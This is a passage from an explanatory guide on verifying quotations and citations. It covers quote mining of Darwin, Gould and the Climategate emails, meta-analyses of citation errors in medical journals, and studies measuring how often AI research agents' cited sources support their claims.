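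Automatic checkers can also damage the reference before they search for it. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, ran 5,514 references from 50 surveys of AI research through such a checker and reported that 17% were "phantoms". His own breakdown does not support reading this as the share of invented works. Of the 939 phantoms, he attributed 737 to real papers whose references the software had garbled while extracting text from PDFs. Another 154 had DOIs that did not work, some because the extraction had cut them short. He classed only 48 as likely pure inventions, or 0.9% of all the references. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

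Other checkers have raised false alarms too. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month checking them and confirmed that 739 were invalid. Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used a language model with web search to recheck 75 references that the main software had classified as hallucinated, and the model classified eight of them as real. Asking a chatbot to do the whole check may produce more false alarms. The Decoder reports that in tests of a tool called CiteAudit, commercial models such as GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, flagged nearly half of the genuine references as hallucinated.

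The likelihood that a flagged reference is invented depends on where the references came from. Suppose a checker catches every invented reference and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. In 10,000 published references, with invented ones at Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, it would correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag about 100. In 10,000 unedited references from the best model in Xu and colleagues' test, it would correctly flag about 1,420 and wrongly flag about 86. Flags on an AI system's unedited reference list are therefore usually right, but most flags on published papers would be wrong, so somebody should check them by hand before accusing an author of inventing a source.

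## Restoring the context of a quotation in the disputes over evolution and climate

Every quotation leaves out some context. Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* uses the word "contextomy" only for cases where the loss changes the meaning. Some people do this to make an opponent's position look foolish. Others do it to borrow the authority of an expert who disagrees with them, which is the usual aim when creationists quote evolutionary biologists against evolution.

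### Darwin's sentence about the eye

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that the idea of natural selection forming the eye "seems, I freely confess, absurd in the highest possible degree". *The Revised Quote Book*, a creationist collection, prints the sentence by itself. *An Old, Out of Context Quotation*, published on the Talk.Origins Archive, a website that answers creationist arguments, prints the whole paragraph.

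Quotations that stop at "absurd" leave out Darwin's explanation of why the idea was not absurd. He argued that if there is a series of eyes from very simple to complex, each useful to its owner, and if eyes vary and offspring inherit the variations, then the difficulty of believing that natural selection formed the eye "should not be considered as subversive of the theory", as a later edition puts it. He then gave examples. Some animals have only clusters of pigment cells that distinguish light from darkness. In some starfish, the light-sensitive layer lies in small hollows filled with clear jelly. The lancelet, a small sea animal, has a little sack of transparent skin with a nerve and a lining of pigment.

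Darwin's reply follows the confession closely in every edition, but the wording differs. Darwin Online, which compares the editions, shows that "Yet reason tells me" came immediately after the confession in 1859 and 1860. In 1861 Darwin inserted a sentence recalling that common sense had once rejected the idea that the Earth moves. From 1866 he dropped the word "possible", so a search of the 1872 edition for "absurd in the highest possible degree" would find nothing, although Darwin did write those words. Talk.Origins Archive's *Claim CA113.1* makes a small mistake by dating the sentence to 1872 but printing the earlier wording. The mistake does not affect the meaning, but it shows why a quotation should be checked against the edition that the quoter used.

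The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote in 1994 that people who quote Darwin's sentence alone must either have read the next lines and suppressed them or have copied half a quotation from somebody else. Some cases are more innocent. Gizmodo's *I'm Tired Of Seeing This Charles Darwin Quote Taken Out Of Context* criticizes a TED-Ed video for also cropping the sentence, even though the video went on to illustrate Darwin's larger point with its own examples.

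### Other ways to cut a passage

The Darwin examples below come from the Talk.Origins Archive, and the John Reader example comes from the Fallacy Files. Reader was writing about fossil hominids, the extinct relatives and possible ancestors of modern humans.

| As quoted | What the quoter left out | The cut |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin could never think about some difficulties with his theory "without being staggered". | The sentence continues: "but, to the best of my judgment, the greater number are only apparent". | Stopping partway through a sentence |
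| Darwin asked of transitional fossils, "why do we not find them embedded in countless numbers". | His answer in the sixth edition was that the fossil record is "incomparably less perfect than is generally supposed". | Giving a question without its answer |
| Reader wrote, "Not many (if any) [fossil hominids] have held the stage for long". | The sentence before is about fossils presented as "the oldest evidence of mankind's existence". | Starting late, and adding words in brackets that change the subject |

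Reader meant that no fossil stays the oldest for long, because people keep finding older ones. Robert Kofahl quoted him in the book *Handy Dandy Evolution Refuter* to argue that scientists had discredited the fossils themselves. Anyone who checked only the text after the quotation would have missed the problem.

Punctuation and capital letters can hide a cut in a quotation. Some people who quoted the "staggered" sentence ended it with an ellipsis, which at least warns the reader that something is missing, but others used a full stop. In a quotation from the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, the Talk.Origins Archive found a "false capital letter", which makes the middle of a sentence look like its beginning.

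Someone may also describe an attitude without adopting it. Ben Bradlee, then editor of *The Washington Post*, has often been quoted as saying "To hell with the news" because he was interested in causes instead. According to Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations*, he was warning a conference that there was "a minor danger in saying it", since anyone who did would attract a "kooky constituency". The full sentence shows that he wasn't speaking for himself, but it doesn't show that he disapproved of campaigning journalism, because the danger he described was in saying such a thing aloud.

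### Gould and the "trade secret" of palaeontology

Gould's case is harder because he was criticising his colleagues. In a 1977 essay for *Natural History* he called the scarcity of transitional fossils "the trade secret of paleontology". Creationist writers quote this, insert an ellipsis, and continue with his remark that palaeontologists view their data "as so bad that we never see the very process we profess to study". The spliced quotation reads like a confession that fossils give no evidence of evolution. One version misdates the essay to 1987.

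The Talk.Origins Archive restores the missing text, in which Gould explains that Darwin expected evolution to be slow and smooth, and blamed the lack of smooth sequences on gaps in the fossil record. He says that palaeontologists have paid "an exorbitant price for Darwin's argument". The "favored account" they are protecting is therefore gradualism, the view that species change slowly and steadily. When an ellipsis replaces this text, the phrase seems to refer to evolution as a whole.

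Gould gives his own conclusion in the next paragraph. He and Eldredge had proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which new species usually form in small, isolated populations over thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then change little. This is very fast by geological standards, so few fossils would record a species forming. Gould wrote that "the modern theory of evolution does not require gradual change", and that Darwinian processes should produce "exactly what we see in the fossil record". When he reprinted the essay in 1980, he added that biologists should reject gradualism, "not Darwinism".

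The quoters presented a dispute about the pace of evolution as a dispute about whether evolution happened. In *Evolution as Fact and Theory* (Gould, 1981), Gould called it "infuriating to be quoted again and again" as admitting that there were no transitional fossils. He said that they were generally lacking between species but "abundant between larger groups". A later protest is weaker evidence than the original passage, because an author may be tempted to reinterpret words that have embarrassed him, but Gould's 1977 essay already contained the essential point.

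### The Quote Mine Project

In 2003 a creationist posted a long list of "Famous quotes from famous evolutionists" to talk.origins, an internet discussion group about evolution. Other members soon found that he had taken it almost word for word from a religious website. Talk.Origins Archive's *The Quote Mine Project* (2003) describes how they divided up the work of finding the sources and published the results. It names 21 people who traced the original contexts, including Jon Barber, who dealt with 29 quotations, many of them hard to find.

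The volunteers judged, by what they called "very generous standards", that only six of the 86 quotations on the list, or 7%, were in context and free of other serious faults. The other 80 included fabrications as well as quote mining, along with quotations from creationists or other doubters whom the list presented as evolutionists, and quotations that came from people with no relevant expertise or were too old to bear on modern biology. About 40% of the list involved punctuated equilibrium, so many entries repeated the same basic mistake.

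The 7% figure describes one list, judged by committed opponents of the man who posted it, and should not be read as an estimate of how often creationists quote fairly. The judges did not describe any blind or independent second rating. Their work is still useful because they printed the longer passage for each quotation and explained their reasoning, so a reader who distrusts them can compare the quotation with the passage. According to the headings in Talk.Origins Archive's *Original Quote Mine Project*, they later added 52 more quotations, including 11 from Darwin and 15 mostly from Gould and Eldredge.

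The volunteers also noticed mistakes that had passed from one list to another. Several websites quoted Darwin as admitting that his speculations "run quite beyond the bounds of true science" and cited page 2 of a book by the historian Neal Gillespie, but the words are on page 63. A shared error like this is good evidence of copying, as with the misprinted physics references that Simkin and Roychowdhury counted.

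Finding page 63 was not enough to recover the context. Gillespie wrote that Darwin made the remark "on the eve of the publication of the Origin", which suggests that the remark was about that book. Darwin made it in a letter to the botanist Asa Gray dated 18 June 1857, more than two years before publication. The two men had been discussing why some species of tree live in widely separated places, and Darwin did not tell Gray about his theory of evolution until a letter of 20 July. Gillespie, who was sympathetic to Darwin, used the sentence to illustrate Darwin's unease about speculative methods, but the creationist lists left out even that explanation.

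One volunteer, John Wilkins, argued that so many distortions could only be "a deliberately planned campaign of disinformation". The number of distortions is reasonable evidence that whoever first assembled the quotations was dishonest. It is much weaker evidence against the people who passed the list on, since copying all 86 quotations at once takes only one careless decision.

### A climate paper without its last sentence

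Critics of climate policy have cut passages in similar ways. In 2005 Steve Milloy, a Fox News columnist, wrote that any human influence on the climate was too small to measure, and attributed this claim to a new study in *Quaternary Science Reviews*. He quoted the researchers as saying that agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, "would be less effective than thought".

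The science writer Carl Zimmer found the study online in about five seconds. In *Quote Mining, Near and Far*, Zimmer (2005) shows that the researchers used their final paragraph to consider what it would mean if past temperatures had varied more, or less, than scientists believed. Their sentence about Kyoto addresses the case in which temperatures had varied more. Milloy kept the words "If that turns out to be the case" but dropped the paragraph's last sentence, where the researchers wrote that this scenario "does not question the general mechanism established within the protocol". They called that mechanism "a breakthrough".

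Milloy could fairly have cited the study to suggest that natural causes may have mattered more than scientists had thought. The quoted passage does not say that the human influence was too small to measure.

### "Hide the decline"

In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, somebody released about 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia without permission. In the most famous, dated 16 November 1999, Phil Jones, a scientist at the unit, wrote that he had just completed "Mike's Nature trick of adding in the real temps" to several series of data, and had done so from 1961 for "Keith's to hide the decline".

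Jones was preparing a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over a thousand years for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) statement on the climate in 1999. Thermometer records cover only a small part of that time, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from evidence such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. "Mike" was Michael Mann, who had published one such reconstruction in *Nature*, and "Keith" was Keith Briffa, whose series came from tree rings.

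Some tree-ring series follow thermometer readings for a while and then depart from them, a problem researchers call divergence. Briffa's series declined after 1960, although thermometers showed no such fall. Jones left out the post-1960 part and used thermometer readings instead. The "decline" was therefore in temperatures estimated from tree rings, but a reader who sees only "hide the decline" could easily think Jones was hiding a fall in measured temperatures.

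The rest of the email does not clear this up. *Was There a "Mike's Nature Trick" to "Hide the Decline?* (2022) prints the sentences that follow, in which Jones lists the months and regions covered by each set of readings and gives estimates for 1999. He was writing to people who already knew what the decline was, so an outsider needs the graph and some knowledge of tree-ring research to understand it.

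The university commissioned an inquiry led by Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant. Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. They accepted that "trick" can mean a clever method, as Jones had explained, and found that researchers at the unit and elsewhere had openly discussed divergence in their publications. They did not assess whether the underlying science was correct.

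They also found that the WMO graph was misleading. Its caption said that it used records such as tree rings "along with historical and long instrumental records", but did not explain that Jones had cut one series off after 1960 or joined thermometer readings to the estimates. Russell and colleagues thought the graph, caption or text should have made both procedures plain, though they did not object to either in itself.

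The email was therefore poor evidence that scientists had invented global warming, though it was good evidence for a narrower complaint about the graph. That complaint matters because, if some tree rings stopped following temperature after 1960, a reader may reasonably wonder how well they followed it during warm periods centuries ago. Someone who saw only the smooth line on the cover would not have known about the divergence.

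Both sides disputed parts of the review. The review mentioned the graph's "iconic significance", and the climate scientists at RealClimate (2010) replied that the cover had been completely obscure until the emails came out. They may well be right, but an obscure graph can still mislead the people who see it. The sceptic Montford argued in *Climategate Inquiries* that this inquiry and two others were hurried and not independent enough. A reader who shares his doubts can still check the finding about the graph, because the email and the caption are public.

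The review was more critical of the unit's and the university's lack of openness. It found that both had been unhelpful in answering freedom of information requests, and it found evidence that people might have deleted emails to make them unavailable to future requests. Showing that one accusation relies on a quotation taken out of context does not clear the accused of the other accusations.

### An email that reads differently in its exchange

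Another released email from Briffa, who edited the journal *Holocene*, looked like an attempt to block a paper. On 4 June 2003 he asked a reviewer for "a hard and if required an extensive case for rejecting". Russell and colleagues asked for the surrounding correspondence and presented it in date order.

Briffa had requested two reviews a year earlier. The first reviewer, Dave Stahle, strongly criticised the analysis and advised rejection, but said the paper could become suitable after substantial extra work. The second reviewer was many months late, and Briffa had already sent a reminder a week earlier. The second reviewer replied the same day, calling the paper "marginal at best". In July Briffa apologised to one of the authors for the delay and offered possible fast-track publication if the authors could deal with the criticisms.

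This makes it unlikely that Briffa was determined to suppress the paper. His wording was still not ideal, as the inquiry acknowledged, because an editor should ask for a review and not for a case against publication. Briffa himself supplied the correspondence, with some names removed. Even so, the dates and the offer to the author are much stronger evidence than the one sentence that circulated.

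### Trenberth's "travesty" and Schneider's "scary scenarios"

In October 2009, Kevin Trenberth of the National Center for Atmospheric Research wrote in one of the released emails that scientists "can't account for the lack of warming at the moment" and that "it is a travesty that we can't". Many people quoted this as a private admission that global warming had stopped or that scientists did not believe in it.

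In his next sentences, Trenberth wrote that satellite data implied there should have been even more warming, that these data were "surely wrong", and that "our observing system is inadequate". He was complaining that scientists lacked the measurements to follow heat through the oceans and atmosphere from year to year, and he had published a paper that year making the same argument. It is fair to quote him as saying that climate scientists could not explain the recent short-term record, but the email does not support the claim that he doubted the long-term warming.

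The words of the climate scientist Stephen Schneider were cut in a similar way twenty years earlier. In October 1989 *Discover* magazine quoted him as saying that to win public support, "we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", and say little about doubts. Critics have often presented this as advice to exaggerate.

Schneider was describing a conflict between two obligations. He first said that scientists must tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". After the passage about scary scenarios, he said that each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Leaving out the beginning and the end makes one side of the conflict look like his recommendation. A critic can still object to the complete passage because Schneider describes honesty as something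 to balance against effectiveness.

### When quoting an opponent's admission is fair

Writers who quote an opponent's concession have a reasonable defence. Courts, historians and journalists all give special attention to what people concede against their own side, and a writer can quote a concession without sharing the speaker's overall view. A creationist may quote Gould on the rarity of transitions between species without believing anything else he wrote.

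Phillip E. Johnson, a prominent critic of Darwinism, did something like this in *The Gorbachev of Darwinism*, published in First Things. He described a quarrel between classical Darwinists and a group led by Gould, and suggested that both sides had kept it quiet to avoid helping creationists. Whether or not he was right about their motives, he told readers that Gould's group was "advocating 'evolution'" while remaining unenthusiastic about Darwin's mechanism. His description would not lead readers to think that Gould was a creationist.

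The defence holds if the author conceded the point, the quoter applies it no more broadly than the author did, and readers can tell that the author drew a different conclusion. If the author answered the difficulty, the quoter should report the answer and may then argue that it fails. The Talk.Origins Archive accepts much the same standard when it says that creationists may dispute Gould's solutions "as long as they present them fairly".

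Darwin made at least one concession that meets the first condition. In 1872 he wrote that the shortage of fossils from before the Cambrian period could not yet be explained, and "may be truly urged as a valid argument against the views here entertained". He then suggested a possible explanation, but he did not withdraw the concession. A historian could fairly quote it as Darwin's view of that problem in 1872. The version on creationist websites adds "problems presented by the fossil record" in brackets, which extends the concession to fossils in general. The concession is also out of date as evidence, because palaeontologists have since found multicellular fossils about 580 million years old and much older fossils that may be single-celled organisms.

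Even an accurately quoted admission is evidence of what one expert thought, and that expert may have been wrong. A writer who wants to show that transitional fossils are missing still has to discuss the fossil record.

The complaint "you took that out of context" needs checking too. Logically Fallacious points out that people use it to soften remarks they regret, and recommends asking them to explain the remark in context. Jones could do that for the word "trick", but his explanation did not remove the fault in the graph.

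### Whether the first impression goes away

Restoring the full passage may not completely undo the effect of the excerpt. Readers tend to take a direct quotation as a sign of what the speaker intended as well as what he said. *Quote … Unquote. Direct Quotation As A Strategic Manoeuvre In The Confrontation Stage* (2006) credits this observation to several researchers, including Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher who has written about contextomy. A cropped quotation can therefore mislead readers about the speaker's intent even when every word is accurate.

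That may make it harder to correct than an ordinary falsehood. Reynolds (2020), in *Why Does Misinformation Persist?*, summarises research suggesting that people are slower to give up implied misinformation than misinformation stated outright, although the reason is uncertain. Psychologists have also found that false information can keep affecting people's judgements after they learn it is false, which they call the continued influence effect. The results are mixed for judgements about a person's character, which damaging quotations are often meant to affect.

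Most of this research is about retracted claims in general. Readers of Darwin's whole paragraph get both a correction and a better explanation of the sentence, which could work better than being told only that the quotation is misleading. When possible, it seems sensible to read the full passage before the quoter's commentary, so that the misleading interpretation does not come first.

### How to restore the context

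The checker first needs the original passage, preferably in the edition that the quoter cites. If the quoter took the words from another writer, the checker still has to trace them back to the original, as Darwin's letter to Gray shows. Sometimes nobody has published the full source. One creationist writer had quoted interviews with scientists, and a volunteer at the Talk.Origins Archive argued that without full transcripts these were quotations "with unverifiable context". Readers should treat them that way, assuming neither that they are fair nor that they are distorted.

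The checker then reads backwards and forwards from the quotation until the author's own conclusion appears. Reading a fixed number of sentences is not enough, because the distance varies. Darwin answered the objection about the eye almost immediately, Gould needed another paragraph, and the important sentence in Reader's article came before the quotation. In a letter or an email, the explanation may be in earlier messages or in a document that both people had in front of them. If the author never reaches a conclusion on the point, the quoter should not supply one.

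The checker should also put back whatever an ellipsis replaced and remove any words that the quoter added in brackets. If the passage now makes a different claim, the edit was unfair. Many edits are harmless, so an ellipsis is only a reason to look. The checker should also see whether the quotation starts and ends where the original sentences do, because an opening capital or a final full stop can hide a cut that an ellipsis would reveal.

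Finally, the checker asks whether the author would accept the use as an accurate account of what they said and meant, even if they disliked it. Jones would hardly welcome the use of his email to criticise the WMO graph, but he left out the declining data and the caption did not mention the omission. Gould could properly reject the use of his essay to deny that transitional fossils exist, because he made no such claim in it.

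Someone checking an AI system's quotation often sees only the passage the system selected, which is also all that GopherCite's scoring model received. An interpretation based only on an excerpt can be wrong. The website QuoteProject prints Darwin's sentence about the eye without its context and explains that he found it absurd to think natural selection could produce an eye. This explanation, whether written by a person or a program, is a natural reading of the sentence alone, but Darwin argued that natural selection could do this.

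An evaluator who asks a language model to check a quotation's context should therefore give it several pages of the source and ask it to quote the author's conclusion and say where it appears. The evaluator can then check the source at that point. Famous cases are a poor test of this because many websites already explain Darwin's sentence about the eye, so a model could answer correctly from its training without examining the passage. A cropped sentence from an obscure report would be a better test, if the evaluator has read the report.

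## Checking that the source supports the claim

A genuine quotation, used in context, can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Most citations in research papers don't quote their sources, and medical researchers have systematically compared citations with sources since de Lacey, Record and Wade's 1985 study.

### How researchers count quotation errors

Researchers choose some journals and randomly sample references from the articles in them. For each reference, they find a sentence that cites it, obtain the source, and check whether it supports the sentence. In the better studies, two people who know the field grade every citation independently and then discuss any disagreements.

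Most studies use three grades for how well a source supports a claim. In the invented examples below, the source is a trial in which a weekly balance class reduced falls by a fifth among 300 women over seventy.

| Grade | Sentence in the citing article | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A balance class reduced falls among older women. | The trial found this. |
| Minor error | A balance class reduced falls in a trial of 330 older women. | The number is wrong, but the finding is the same. |
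| Major error | Balance classes prevent hip fractures in older women. | The trial did not count fractures. |

In some major errors, the cited source contradicts the claim. Mogull reprints an example from a study of public health journals. An article stated that its subjects' average blood lead was below the level usually associated with poor kidney function, but it cited a study of rats in which kidney problems persisted after blood lead had returned to normal.

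The line between major and minor errors is less clear. Mogull's example of a minor overgeneralisation is a statement that blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) were not associated with cancer, when the cited study had looked only at breast cancer. A reader interested in lung cancer might consider that error major.

Researchers often report how well the graders agreed as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

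κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each accept 85% of the citations. If they chose at random, both would accept 72.25% and both would reject 2.25%, so they would agree on 74.5%. If they actually agree on 93%, kappa is (0.93 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.73. Baethge and Jergas also found an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported one, with a range from 0.61 to 0.96.

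Agreement between graders can be much worse for minor errors. Jergas and Baethge found one study that calculated kappa separately for minor errors, and it was only 0.26. Graders also need a rule for loosely worded claims. If an article states that psychiatrists have long debated some question, a strict grader would want a source about the history of the debate. Jergas and Baethge accepted papers from the debate itself, and they thought most other researchers did the same.

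### How often medical articles misreport their sources

Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations or references. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors affected 8.0% of the quotations and minor errors 7.8%. The 16.9% also includes some secondary citations, which point to a review instead of the original study.

The confidence interval describes the average error rate, but individual studies vary far more. Baethge and Jergas's 95% prediction interval for the total error rate in another study runs from 5% to 46%, so the average is a poor guide to any one journal. A journal's prestige doesn't help much either, since more frequently cited journals had only slightly lower error rates.

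Most of the errors seem to matter to the articles that contain them. Baethge and Jergas cite a 2020 study in which Baethge rated 21% of wrong quotations as highly important to the article's message, 74% as moderately important and 5% as negligible.

They found no improvement over time, including in the last decade. The estimated trend is almost flat, but by my calculation from its confidence interval, a rate of 17% could have fallen to about 13% or risen to about 20% over ten years.

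The apparent improvement between the two reviews by the same researchers came from a change in method. Their 2015 estimate was 25.4%, but when they applied the newer method to the 28 older studies, they got 17.0%.

The studies differed mainly in the denominator they used. Suppose an article lists 50 references and cites them 83 times in the text, and 12 of those citations misreport the source. The error rate is 24% if the errors are divided by references and 14.5% if they are divided by citations. Many studies divided by references and called the result a percentage, although one reference can produce several errors.

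Mogull recalculated the error rate for 15 studies. They had recorded 804 errors for 3,337 references, a ratio of 0.241. Only five had counted the quotations in the text, so he estimated the number for the other ten by assuming authors cite each reference 1.66 times on average. This gave 5,535 quotations in total and an error rate of 14.5%. Where the data allowed, he also excluded secondary citations, which he estimated separately at 10.4%.

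His correction may go too far. In several of the ten studies, the graders recorded at most one error per reference. Adding the reference's other citations to the denominator without checking them for errors makes the error rate too low. In Mogull's data, 21.3% of quotations were wrong in the five studies that had counted quotations, and 11.5% in the ten for which he estimated the number. Baethge and Jergas used a similar estimate for 22 studies and found an error rate of 12.7% in those and 21.5% in the rest. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, but one in six looks like a cautious estimate.

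Both reviews leave out studies of how authors cite a single paper. Researchers often choose such a paper because they suspect that people misquote it, as with the 1980 letter on opioid addiction, so including these studies would raise the average error rate. One of them found major errors in 53 of 150 references to an article on hand surgery.

Even the 17% figure appears to have been miscited. Schneider (2025), in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, quotes a speech in which Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, said that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the cited paper's findings. He apparently meant Baethge and Jergas's review, which Schneider cites below the quotation. But the review covers only medicine, and its total includes wrong patient numbers and correct facts cited to the wrong paper. Thorp's sentence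 would probably count as a minor error by Mogull's definitions.

### How often AI systems' sources support their claims

Paying doctors to check thousands of citations is expensive, so researchers who study AI systems often use another language model as the grader. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their method, SourceCheckup, tests whether the cited sources support each medical statement in a model's answer. In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), they reported that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time on whether a source was relevant.

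According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, their main result was that working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing it. "Fully supported" is a demanding standard for a long answer. If an answer contains ten statements and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that the whole answer is fully supported is about 35%. Researchers could therefore describe the same output by reporting either that 10% of statements lacked support or that 65% of answers were not fully supported.

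Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as deep research agents, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open-source models. They report using 130 research questions, although the models' success rates are more consistent with 30 questions per model. Each check paired one sentence with one web page it cited. A program tested whether the link worked, and a language model then gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

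For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. Support for the facts was much lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The lowest score among the open-source models was 24%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the results show that a relevant page may not support the claim, so glancing at its title is not enough to check a citation.

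Two of the grading rules probably lowered the scores. The judge had to fail a pair when it was uncertain, so some of the failed claims may have been supported. When several sentences came before a single link, the software assigned the link to all of them, even if it was meant only for the last. A third rule was lenient, because a claim could pass if it was merely consistent with the page. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

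They also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The abstract gives the average fall, 42 percentage points, as "approximately 42%". Onweller and colleagues blame information overload. Another possible cause is that reports based on more searches contain more uncited sentences before each link, and the software would attribute those sentences to the link. Either way, more searches do not necessarily make a report better supported.

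In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined the inner workings of the open-source systems Nvidia AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among several language-model agents. One type of agent condenses search results, another writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The researchers sampled up to ten sentences per type of agent for each of 20 research tasks and discarded those that did not need a citation. A sentence failed if the agent's inputs did not fully support it, if it relied on uncited material, or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

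Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sentences, but an AI-Q agent that summarised all the documents returned by a search made mistakes in 62.0%. The orchestrators' error rates were 16.8% for MS-Agent, 30.9% for AI-Q and 92.5% for TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. Most of the mistakes that AI-Q's orchestrator introduced into final reports were citation faults, such as dropping a source that an earlier agent had supplied. About 31% were claims that its inputs did not support. A sentence counted as a mistake may therefore be true, and the system may even have found good evidence for it.

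A sentence that passed may also be false. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with what that agent had received, not with the original web pages, so an orchestrator that accurately repeated an earlier agent's mistake would pass. Their figures can help developers see where to make repairs, but they do not estimate how often the cited pages support the finished report.

Scores on other tests vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, the share of citations whose pages supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues drew some of their questions from the first test,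 yet their best model scored 77%. Grading rules may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differed, but a support rate means little unless readers know how the citations were graded.

### Why these rates can't be compared with the human one

Onweller and colleagues' failure rates for AI systems range from 23% to 76%, compared with 17% for medical authors. AI systems may well cite less accurately, but these studies can't establish that.

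The human and AI figures come from different material and were graded differently. The human figure comes mostly from peer-reviewed medical articles published between 1984 and 2022, which authors and editors had a chance to correct before publication. The AI reports covered many subjects and had no human editor. Graders of medical articles can record a wrong patient number as a minor error, but a yes-or-no judge has to pass or fail it. Hirsch and colleagues also counted missing citations as mistakes, while Baethge and Jergas found no study of medical articles that had measured them.

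Graders' mistakes can also change the result considerably. A grader's sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims it fails, and its specificity is the share of supported claims it passes. Suppose 10% of a system's claims are unsupported, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. Out of 1,000 claims, it would correctly fail 90 and wrongly fail 135, so the study would report a failure rate of 22.5%.

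An agreement figure such as GPT-4's 88% doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common. If the doctors approved 88% of the sources, a judge that approved every source would also agree with them 88% of the time. Hirsch and colleagues report that their judge chose the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people. This is a respectable result because choosing among six labels is harder than answering yes or no, but 50 sentences is a small sample.

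A fair comparison would have the same people grade human and AI citations on the same subjects, using the same rules and without knowing which were which. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, human reviewers assessed whether sources supported the claims of a 2024 and a 2026 version of ChatGPT, but they knew which version had written each answer, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have influenced the ratings. The researchers also asked for references in a follow-up question, so the results may not apply to systems that search before answering.

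### Programs that check for support

An author or editor could use the same kind of judge to look for errors before publication. M. Janina Sarol, Jodi Schneider and colleagues have been working on this for medical papers. Schneider lists a journal article for which they labelled citations in biomedical publications and built models to assess them. She also lists a talk at the 2025 Peer Review Congress on using large language models to find quotation errors. Developers need labelled citations because they can't measure a checker's sensitivity or specificity without knowing which citations are wrong.

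People don't always agree on those labels, as the kappa of 0.26 for minor errors shows. The same difficulty affects tests of automated checkers. Onweller and colleagues cite a comparison of fact-checking models on 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous labels substantially changed the models' ranking. They also cite AttributionBench, which tests whether models can judge if a source supports a claim. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only 80% on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. GPT-3.5 is old, so current models may do better.

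*sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a free program that checks manuscripts on the author's computer. To test a claim, it downloads the cited paper and selects the sections closest in meaning to the claim. A small language model, Qwen3 8B, then judges whether those sections support it. If the model finds no support, the program looks for more specific sentences and runs the model again.

The paper's most prominent result, 98.5% recall (also called sensitivity), comes from a test on faults much simpler than unsupported claims. Samsonau planted 68 faults, each either a citation with no entry in the reference list or a cross-reference to a part of the paper that did not exist, and the program found 67. Finding them requires no understanding of the cited work, but a hurried reader could take the result to mean that the program catches nearly all unsupported claims. Samsonau gives neither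 sensitivity nor specificity for the claim-support check.

The program completed its checks on 27 of 30 real papers and reported 1,755 possible problems, about 65 per paper. Another language model, Claude Sonnet, reviewed 379 of them and judged 14% to be real problems and 60% to be false alarms. It was uncertain about the other 26%. Most of the 1,755 concerned whether references existed or had the right details, so these figures are little help in judging how well the program checks whether a source supports a claim. Samsonau attributes many of the false alarms to a crude title search that he has since replaced.

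This kind of checker can also miss support that exists. It may select the wrong sections, or the decisive number may be in a table that it parses incorrectly. Sometimes it can't obtain the source. In Samsonau's example of a typical paper with 50 references, the program can download the full text of only 30.

When a checker says that a source supports a claim, it helps to include the passage so the evaluator can judge it directly. Confirming that a source does not support a claim takes more work, since someone has to search the rest of the source for evidence the checker may have missed.

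## A case worked through: the 1980 letter on opioid addiction

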